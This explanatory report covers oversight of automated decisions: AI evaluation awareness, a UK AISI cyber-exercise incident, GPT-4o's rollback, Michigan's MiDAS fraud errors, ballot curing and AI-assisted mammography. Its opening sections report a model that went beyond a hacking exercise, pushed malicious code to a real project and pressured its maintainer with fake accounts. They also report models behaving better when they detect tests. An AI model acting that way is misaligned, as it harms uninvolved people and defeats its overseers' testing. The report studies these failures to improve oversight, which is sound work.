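Suppose that a model misbehaves on one real prompt in 1,000, but recognises 99 per cent of test prompts as tests and behaves perfectly on those. The tests will then show an average of one failure in 100,000 prompts, a hundredth of the true rate. Running more of the same tests will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

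The assumption of perfect behaviour is extreme, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which behaviour in the two settings differed by more than 1 per cent in only five, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. But Li and colleagues refer to experiments in which altering the internal signals that models use to recognise tests changed their safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one advanced model because the model commented on being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

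An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that the opposite error can also occur. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports no real-world harm.

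The model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation offline and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone, but it attacked as often as before when they let it carry on with the task. A test made up of direct questions would therefore have made the model look much better behaved than it was.

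They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 attempted a comparable attack in 60 per cent of runs. Two later Anthropic models did so much less often, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. This large improvement may not carry over to real use, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

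### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An average score can hide unreliable answers even without rare prompts or suspicious models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

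On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and related prompts, the same models averaged 86 per cent. Some of this drop is expected because the chance of at least one error rises with the number of answers. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, independently on each question, will get four in a row right about 89 per cent of the time and 20 in a row about 54 per cent. An automated process that depends on 20 correct answers would then fail about 46 per cent of the time.

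All five models scored 100 per cent when one success in several attempts was enough. They could do these tasks but did not succeed on every attempt. A user who asks only once cannot know whether that attempt is one of the successful ones.

These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. They are more useful for finding where the errors occur. Questions about pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text questions. An organisation with few reviewers could have them start with the answers that depend on an image.

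Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google DeepMind is also holding a three-week public contest, with $50,000 in prizes, to find simple tasks that the best models still fail. Outsiders may think of questions that the designers would not, but a contest that rewards surprising failures does not measure how common they are.

### What people can review

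Reading a billion answers a day would take about a million reviewers, since one person spending half a minute on each gets through 960 in an eight-hour shift. People can instead review releases, where one decision affects every answer that follows. Their earliest opportunity to do so is in expert trials before a release. The GPT-4o testers did have the impression that something was off, and OpenAI's new policy is to give such impressions more weight.

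After a release, reviewers can read a random sample of conversations, within the limits of users' privacy. If 5 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user and an update raises this to 10 per cent, reviewers would expect about 50 cases in a sample of 1,000 answers before the update and 100 after it. Chance usually moves such counts by ten or less, so a few people could detect the change within a day if they had agreed on what counts as flattery. A sample this size would rarely catch the one-in-a-million stuck answer. Reviewers reading 1,000 answers a day would wait almost three years on average to see one, unless another program picked out suspicious answers.

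Users can report problems from any conversation, but they have little reason to complain when a model praises their business plan. Records that do not depend on anyone's opinion can fill part of this gap. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute's security team discovered the July incident from unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The team did not have to rely on the model's account, which was wrong about who was real.

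A *staged release* gives a small share of users the new version first. This allows a larger test than is possible before release, on real prompts, with less risk than a full release. If the new model gives 1 per cent of a billion daily answers, that is 10 million answers a day, and the one-in-a-million fault appears about ten times a day instead of 1,000. But someone has to be measuring the fault for the test to reveal it. The A/B test of GPT-4o gave the update to a small group of real users, and sycophancy got through because OpenAI was counting signs of approval. OpenAI says it may add an earlier stage for volunteers who want to give direct feedback, which could reveal complaints that users can't express with a thumbs-up button.

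The fallback is a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version. By Sunday 27 April 2025, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Like the engineers who moved the French Bee flight plan aside, OpenAI did not have to understand the cause first, but it needed an older version that it could still run and whose faults it already knew.

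About five days passed between the first users receiving the update and the end of the rollback. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1 per cent of users for that time, the update would have reached about 5 million people instead of up to 500 million. A rollback can't reverse what users have already done, such as resigning from a job after a model praised the idea. A developer also can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

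## Public decisions without and with a way to correct errors

In August 2017, Michigan was refunding $20.8 million to people its unemployment agency had wrongly accused of fraud. The agency could reverse its software's decisions, as OpenAI could withdraw its update, but the oldest dated back almost four years. By then, some of the accused had filed for bankruptcy or lost their homes.

The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went into use in October 2013. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that it cost about $44 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. The state hoped it would let the agency do without more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. Until August 2015, MiDAS could flag a suspected fraud, record a finding of guilt and start collecting money without anyone looking at the case. The White House cited MiDAS as a warning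 in the Blueprint. It listed "ballot curing" as a good example, the procedure by which many states let voters fix a mail ballot whose signature is in doubt.

### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

MiDAS followed "logic trees", branching lists of rules that the agency had written, and did not use machine learning. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the steps. When an employer's wage report did not match what a claimant had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen to deal with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency.

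Some of the multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant had indicated that the mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no programming to assess it.

Many of the mismatches came from the way the agency calculated weekly income. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, while claimants had to report their income week by week. To compare the two, the agency spread the quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. For example, a roofer might earn $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job, and truthfully report no income for the other eight. The employer would report $6,500, which the agency would spread over 13 weeks at $500 a week. The roofer would then appear to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks without work.

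Other mismatches arose because records were missing. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, found that some data was lost in the move from the mainframe. MiDAS also couldn't read forms that claimants had faxed, because the agency stored scanned documents in a separate system. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported that he quit his job in August 2013. The agency accused him of fraud anyway, and its representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed none.

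Few of these scenarios were unexpected. People who claim unemployment benefit have usually worked for part of a quarter, so the averaging rule went wrong on ordinary cases. Testers who checked MiDAS against the agency's rules would probably have passed it, at least on the averaging and the treatment of silence, because the errors were in the rules. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who directed the agency from April 2014, testified that apart from occasional hiccups "it did what we thought it was to do", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

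### Notices that did not arrive

A questionnaire can be a safeguard if people receive it and understand what is at stake. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to state plainly that the form was about fraud and to include the amounts involved. The agency's new form omitted both the facts behind the accusation and the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

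Many people never saw the form. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long stopped receiving benefits. According to the complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*, some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts, and the agency did not check whether postal addresses were current. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. She was careless, but the designers could have expected plenty of people to ignore messages from an office they no longer dealt with.

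The finding came next, usually at night, in two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. A claimant who did not protest within 30 days owed the overpayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. State law set the penalty, which was the highest in the country. Cahoo's overpayment was $7,095, and her penalty was $28,380. If claimants did not pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

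The cases of two men who later brought a class action show how the deadline worked in practice. Teddy Broe missed the deadline because the notices had gone to an online account he no longer used. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) records that he wrote to explain this in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late. Grant Bauserman protested in time. The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which intercepted his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. In September the agency declared its finding "null and void". Both men eventually got their money back.

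### What the agency found when it looked again

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned Moffett-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often. It then re-examined every case from the MiDAS period in which someone was penalized for fraud and had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results. The overall percentage is calculated from the other two.

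| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% |

Another widely quoted figure, 93 per cent, comes from an earlier stage of the work, when the agency had re-examined 22,427 automatic findings (Associated Press, 2017). The period's fraud cases, including those that went to appeal, involved 49,910 people. The agency attributes about 40,000 wrongful accusations to errors in the system, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

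In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud, so they still owed those benefits. Other findings were reversed because the employer would not supply a weekly breakdown of wages, which left the accusation unproven. The 85 per cent therefore measures how often the agency could not support a finding of fraud, and the share of people who had made no mistake was smaller. But the penalty applied only to fraud, so someone who had received $1,000 by an honest mistake should have repaid $1,000, not $5,000.

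In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the class action, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people shared the settlement. They were roughly one in twelve of those wrongly accused, and their average share was $6,250 before legal fees. The settlement covered only people who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard, and in many cases the agency had never collected anything.

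### Why most flags fall on honest people

Even a detector much more accurate than MiDAS would accuse many innocent people if fraud is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a program classifies 95 per cent of both fraudulent and honest claims correctly. It flags 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the 99,000 honest ones, or 4,950. Of the 5,900 flagged claims, 84 per cent are honest.

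In general, let *b* be the share of claims that are fraudulent (the *base rate*), *s* the share of frauds that the program flags, and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags by mistake. Then

P(honest, given a flag) = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]

The result depends heavily on *b*, as the same program shows when the amount of fraud changes.

| Fraudulent claims | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of flags |
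|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 17% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 98% |

The program judges 95 per cent of claims correctly in every row. If testers tried it on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, only 5 per cent of its flags would fall on honest people, and an agency might reasonably think it safe to act on them. When only one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, the program would have to clear about 99.9 per cent of honest claims to reduce the share of flags that fall on honest people to 10 per cent.

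The 84 per cent in the example is close to the figure for MiDAS only by coincidence. Nobody knows how much fraud there was among Michigan's claims, and a program that treats a failure to reply as guilt is worse than the one in the example. The calculation still shows why a flag should only start an inquiry. The flag is useful because it raises the chance of fraud from 1 per cent to 16 per cent, but no one should lose a tax refund on a 16 per cent chance of guilt.

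The agency had an early reason to question its flags. Charette reports that suspected frauds rose to about five times the average under the old system, and that the agency's income from fraud cases rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Either the old system had been missing most of the fraud in the state or the new one was producing false alarms. The agency proclaimed a success. The figures it was watching, like the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o, improved when the software made a certain kind of mistake.

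### What the investigators changed

In the table of reversals, the error rate is 85 per cent without human review and 44 per cent with it. Review may not explain the difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The table also omits any case that an investigator dismissed, because the agency counted only the findings that remained.

The published figures don't show whether investigators caught most of the errors or none of them. Suppose the cases sent to investigators were as weak as the automatic ones, with 85 in every 100 wrong, and that investigators confirmed all 15 sound cases. For 44 per cent of the surviving findings to be wrong, about 12 of the 85 wrong cases must have survived too, so the investigators would have caught about 86 per cent of the errors. But if the software sent them stronger cases, of which only 44 per cent were wrong, they may have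 caught none.

Either way, nearly 10,000 wrong findings got past a person. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872 reversals of cases that staff had handled:

- In 72 per cent, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.
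- In 15 per cent, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5 per cent, the agency already had the information, but it had arrived after the decision.
- In 5 per cent, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In the remaining 0.5 per cent, the hearings office had sent the case back.

So nearly three quarters of these errors came from a rule that applied to both staff and software. The District Court found that staff could make fraud determinations, but used the same logic trees, which treated a missing questionnaire as guilt. An investigator who applies the software's rules to its records has the same weakness as the NATS backup, which ran the same program as the primary system. In the base-rate example, a second check that is also 95 per cent accurate and makes its errors independently would reduce the share of fraud findings made against honest people from 84 to about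 22 per cent, while one that repeats the first check would leave it at 84 per cent.

The consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review each of the software's proposed decisions. This would have been better than no review, but an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, while one who agreed could go on to the next case. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh, though in hindsight that reluctance was a useful safeguard.

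### Appeals reached one wrong finding in ten

Michigan's rules did allow a claimant to ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative law judge, ask for a rehearing, appeal to a commission and finally go to court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court cited these stages in 2023 when it ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from a suit by Cahoo and three others. All four had been sent notices and could have protested before they lost any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutionally adequate.

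According to the agency's own figures, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while about 44,000 findings in cases without an appeal were wrong. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10 per cent of the wrong findings.

An appeal works only if several things happen in turn. The person has to learn of the decision in time, decide to contest it and then win. With invented numbers, if 30 per cent of wrongly accused people learn in time, 40 per cent of those appeal and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed, the process corrects

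0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108

or about 11 per cent of the errors. Perfect judges would raise this only to 12 per cent. Telling twice as many people in time would raise it to about 22 per cent. Notices and deadlines are therefore as much a part of the fallback as the judge is, and in this example they are the part most worth improving. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. The complaint also cites a finding by the state's auditor that the agency had left more than 90 per cent of calls about appeals unanswered.

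The results of the appeals that got through were a warning about the other cases. The state auditor found that only 8 per cent of these appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This figure alone could not establish the error rate, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But judges had also named the system as the cause. One blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS when he threw out the case against Kester in April 2014, and another wrote that July that the system could not read certain information. The agency kept making automatic findings for more than a year after that.

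The agency could have measured the problem in a week, because a small sample is enough to show that a system is usually wrong. If staff had picked 100 automatic findings at random and contacted the claimants, they would have expected to find about 85 wrong, with a margin of error of about 7. At half an hour a case, the check would have taken 50 hours.

### What Michigan changed

Michigan law now prohibits fraud findings based only on a discrepancy that a computer has identified. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), an agreement in a federal lawsuit made the agency's own reforms binding. The complaint in Cahoo's case alleges that staff who took over from the software after August 2015 exercised no more discretion than it had. A law that requires a person to take part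 cannot by itself ensure that the person exercises discretion.

The state has also replaced the online accounts where many notices went unread. CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* describes a new platform, MiUI, that is easier to use on a phone. Legal changes that took effect in July 2026 include a revised appeal process and more chances to have a debt waived for hardship, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment law changes in effect*.

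Detecting fraud remains necessary. Bridge Michigan notes that the agency paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the Covid-19 pandemic. A later audit identified more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Checking recipients against a list of deaths is a good use of software, although a person should still confirm that each match is correct.

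### Comparing signatures on mail ballots

In many parts of the United States, election offices use software to check whether the signature on a mail ballot matches the one on file. The software typically scores how closely the two signatures match on features such as shape, slant and spacing. If the score is above a cutoff, the ballot goes forward. Otherwise, an official looks at it. With a higher cutoff, the software flags more forgeries but also more genuine signatures.

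The White House identified several groups of voters for whom signature matching is less likely to work: those with mental or physical disabilities, those with short or hyphenated names, and those who have changed their name. A likely reason for the first group is that a tremor can make each signature different from the last. A short name has few strokes to compare, so one unusual letter probably counts for more, and people with a hyphenated name may not always write both halves. Someone who has married may sign a name that does not appear in the old signature, a problem much like the one that stranded the employee on the roof terrace.

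An official can recognise some of these situations. They may notice that two signatures share a first name and an address, or that both show the same shaky hand. But if the only signature on file is 15 years old and looks nothing like the new one, the official sees the same mismatch that the software detected. Comparing the images again adds little, whereas the voter knows who signed the ballot.

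### How curing brings in the voter

Ballot curing lets voters confirm their ballots when software has wrongly flagged them, or there is some other problem, and an official's review has not settled the matter. In 2022, laws in at least 24 states required it. Election officials contact the voter by telephone, email or post, depending on the state, and the voter supplies a new signature or other information that confirms the ballot. Some federal courts have held that the Constitution requires a procedure of this kind.

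The base-rate calculation strengthens the case for curing. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100,000 mail ballots are forged, and the software questions 3 per cent of genuine signatures and 90 per cent of forged ones. Officials review the questioned ballots and clear 80 per cent of the genuine ones, but they also mistakenly clear 20 per cent of the forgeries. Of the genuine voters whom officials then contact, 70 per cent confirm their ballots.

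| Stage | Genuine ballots in doubt | Forged ballots in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| After the software | 2,999 | 18 |
| After an official's review | 600 | 14 |
| After curing | 180 | 14 |

After two checks, about 98 per cent of the ballots still in doubt are genuine. If the office rejected them all, it would discard 600 valid votes to stop 14 forgeries. Curing saves 420 of those votes without letting any of the 14 forgeries through, if officials reach the registered voter and not the forger. It may also help to catch forgers, since a voter who gets a call about a ballot they never sent can report it.

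The 180 votes still lost belong to people who did not respond. With curing, as with MiDAS, people who do not respond lose by default. If only half of the voters responded, the number of lost votes would rise to 300. People who move often or don't answer unknown callers are probably at the greatest risk, so a state that only sends letters may save fewer votes than one that also telephones. The number of states with a cure law is a poor guide to how well curing works, because it does not measure how many voters each office reaches.

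### Who has to make the first move

Both systems asked people to respond to a message before a deadline, and Michigan gave them longer to appeal than an election office usually can. The systems differed in how they treated a mismatch. Cure laws are written on the assumption that some genuine signatures will not match, so the election office has a procedure ready before the first ballot arrives and asks a flagged voter for better evidence. Michigan sent flagged people a request that didn't explain the accusation before it reached a verdict.

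The timing also differed. Election officials try to reach voters while their ballots can still count, because nobody can add a vote after the election is over. Michigan could return money later, which may have made prior checks seem less urgent, but a refund in 2017 did not restore a house lost in 2015. The agency also had no deadline comparable to election day. It was examining claims up to six years old and could have waited another month to reach someone.

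Treating those claimants the way election offices treat voters would have required a fairly small staff. MiDAS produced about 67,700 fraud findings in 22 months, including those that were appealed. If a person had spent half an hour on each finding, trying to reach the claimant and asking for a payslip, the work would have required about 11 full-time employees, or 44 at two hours each. Both figures are far below the more than 400 jobs the state had hoped to save.

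Some claimants would still have been hard to find. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and conceded that she should have kept her address up to date. She also admitted misreporting her wages, but said it was a mistake. She later agreed to a finding of fraud and a debt of $6,793.70 in a bankruptcy settlement. The agency's letters to her old address began coming back at the end of 2014, and its October 2016 notice that it had reconsidered her case came back too. She says she learned of the findings only when she tried to claim benefits again in 2017. By then the agency had collected $5,983.71 from her, partly by taking a share of her wages, so it must have known where she worked.

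## Cancer screening and how well people catch a machine's errors

Michigan's figures could not show how many of the software's errors its investigators caught. A randomised trial gives a fairer comparison because it assigns cases to groups by chance. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four breast-screening sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), as European guidelines recommend. In the other, software scored the mammograms first, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read them.

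### The MASAI trial

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure used in the trial, which is called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they could switch on marks that highlighted suspicious spots, but only after reading the scan without them. For the riskiest 1 per cent of scans, radiologists were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist made the final decision in every case.

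The software failed to process 342 scans, so two radiologists read those in the ordinary way. This fallback was easy to trigger because a missing score is an obvious failure.

The table combines the detection and workload results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the later follow-up.

| | Software, then one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
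|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. At the rate of 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the reduction in readings saved about 970 hours. The radiologists using the software recalled 83 more women than the other group and found 76 more cancers, so there were very few extra false alarms.

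### Cancers that surfaced later

A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 without it.

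The 12 per cent difference could easily be due to chance, as the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial therefore did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they narrowly did so. The trial is good evidence that, with the software's help, the clinics could drop the second reading for more than nine scans in ten without serious harm.

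The two groups were alike at the start, so they should have had about the same number of cancers. But by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the software group and 355 in the other. In the software group, radiologists found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer surfaced later. Some of the remaining 65 may be slow cancers that the other group's next screening will find. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The types of cancer suggest that such harmless cancers are not the main explanation, since most of the extra cancers were invasive and the lowest grade of the non-invasive kind did not increase. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

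Radiologists found 80.5 per cent of all the cancers at screening with the software, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. The slow-growing cancers raise the first figure somewhat, because they count as successes in the group screened with the software but do not yet appear in the other group.

The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists other limits of the trial, which used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have adopted the method anyway, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing a bolder change, replacing the second radiologist with software.

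### When to pass a case to a person

The Swedish procedure is a form of deferral, because the score determines which scans a second radiologist reads. Reading every scan twice is inefficient. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that second readings find 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings.

C. K. Chow published a basic rule for deferral in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and *c* for passing the case to someone else. The software should decide only if its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *c* is 0.2, so the software decides when it is more than 80 per cent sure and passes the other cases to someone else.

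Chow's rule includes a single price for passing on a case, however good or bad the reviewer is. Later researchers added the reviewer's own mistakes, a step that *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues. The software should pass on a case if

machine's expected cost of error > person's expected cost of error + cost of review

A worked example can use the Swedish results, in which Lång and colleagues counted cancers by score among the first 40,000 or so women in the software group. The example uses invented losses of 1 unit for a reading by a radiologist, 50 for a needless recall and 5,000 for a missed cancer. It also assumes that a radiologist finds 80 per cent of cancers and needlessly recalls one healthy woman in 100. If the software clears a scan by itself, the expected loss is the chance of cancer times 5,000. If a radiologist reads the scan, the expected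 loss is a fifth of that amount, plus about 0.5 for needless recalls and 1 for the reading.

| Score | Cancers per 1,000 scans | Cost if the software clears the scan | Cost if a radiologist reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 8–9 | 4.7 | 23.6 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 362 | 74 |

Under this rule, the software would clear scans scoring 1 to 7 on its own and pass the rest to radiologists. Radiologists would never see 77 per cent of the scans, and the programme would miss 6 of the 244 cancers found, or 2.5 per cent. Researchers who analysed 30,724 Norwegian scans found a similar trade-off. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that the Norwegian scheme would cut human reading by about 70 per cent and miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found.

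The decision about the lowest scores is sensitive to the assumed cost of a missed cancer and the estimated cancer rate. If a missed cancer costs more than about 9,500 units, a radiologist should read every scan, as happened in Sweden. The estimate of 0.2 cancers per 1,000 is based on only six cases, and chance could produce six even if the true average were as high as 13. At 13, reading the scans would be cheaper even with the original costs. The six also exclude any cancers that radiologists missed in scans the software had labelled low-risk.

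### Confident mistakes

A deferral rule can be no better than the probabilities it uses. Chow assumed these were known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they are usually unknown in practice, and cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when estimates of them are far off.

The estimates are most likely to be wrong for unexpected cases. Suppose a woman has a tumour whose appearance was very rare in the scans used to develop the software, and the software gives her scan a score of 2. The rule then treats her chance of cancer as 1 in 5,000 and clears her. More radiologists would not help her, because the rule would not send them her scan.

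Low scores on real cancers are not unusual. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 45 per cent of interval cancers had scored 10, so more than half scored 9 or less. Many of these were probably invisible at the time of screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening scans of 46 women with interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 19. The AI model had marked the right place in 16 scans and the wrong place in 11.

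The Swedish trial may also show a weak spot. Radiologists with the software found more cancers of most types than those without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be subtle on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software tends to give these cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not support this, and a difference of nine could well be chance.

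### How many random audits it takes

To find confident mistakes, someone has to check cases that the rule would not send for human review. A clinic can pick some of the low-scoring scans at random and have a radiologist read them without seeing the score. Random selection is important because it can catch kinds of error that nobody has thought to look for.

If a share *e* of the confident cases are wrong, and an auditor recognises a share *s* of the errors, each audit finds an error with probability *es*. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, the number of audits needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error is about

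*n* = 3 / (*es*)

The table assumes that auditors recognise 80 per cent of errors and read 50 scans an hour.

| Errors among confident cases | Audits needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 375 | 7.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,750 | 75 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | 18,750 | 375 hours |

The rate in the last row is close to the rate at which radiologists found cancers in scans scored 1 to 7. During the first part of the trial, about 2,000 scans a month fell into that group. A clinic that audited 5 per cent of them would check about 100 a month. It would need three years to be fairly sure of seeing an error that affects one scan in 1,000, and the software would probably have changed by then.

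Because cancer is rare, a catastrophic failure can also produce few errors. If a faulty update made the system give every woman a score of 1, it would misjudge only about 6 scans in 1,000. An auditor would need to check about 600 scans for a 95 per cent chance of finding a missed cancer. In this case, staff would notice much sooner that nobody was getting a 10, so a clinic should also monitor the spread of scores.

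Old scans with known results allow a quicker check. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so they could run updated software on them and compare its scores with the women's outcomes. Running an update on a hundred scans with confirmed cancers would show within minutes whether it had made the software much worse. Random audits of current scans are still necessary because the stored scans come from one type of machine and include only cancers that someone eventually found. A cancer registry can be used to find missed cancers among all the women screened, but only after those cancers are diagnosed, up to two years later.

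### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read even the scans that the software gave the lowest risk scores. When one of those scans shows cancer, this reading protects the woman only if the radiologist is willing to disagree with the software.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists catch a machine's errors, using 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

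| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, a far higher share than with software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every scan, so the table doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions.

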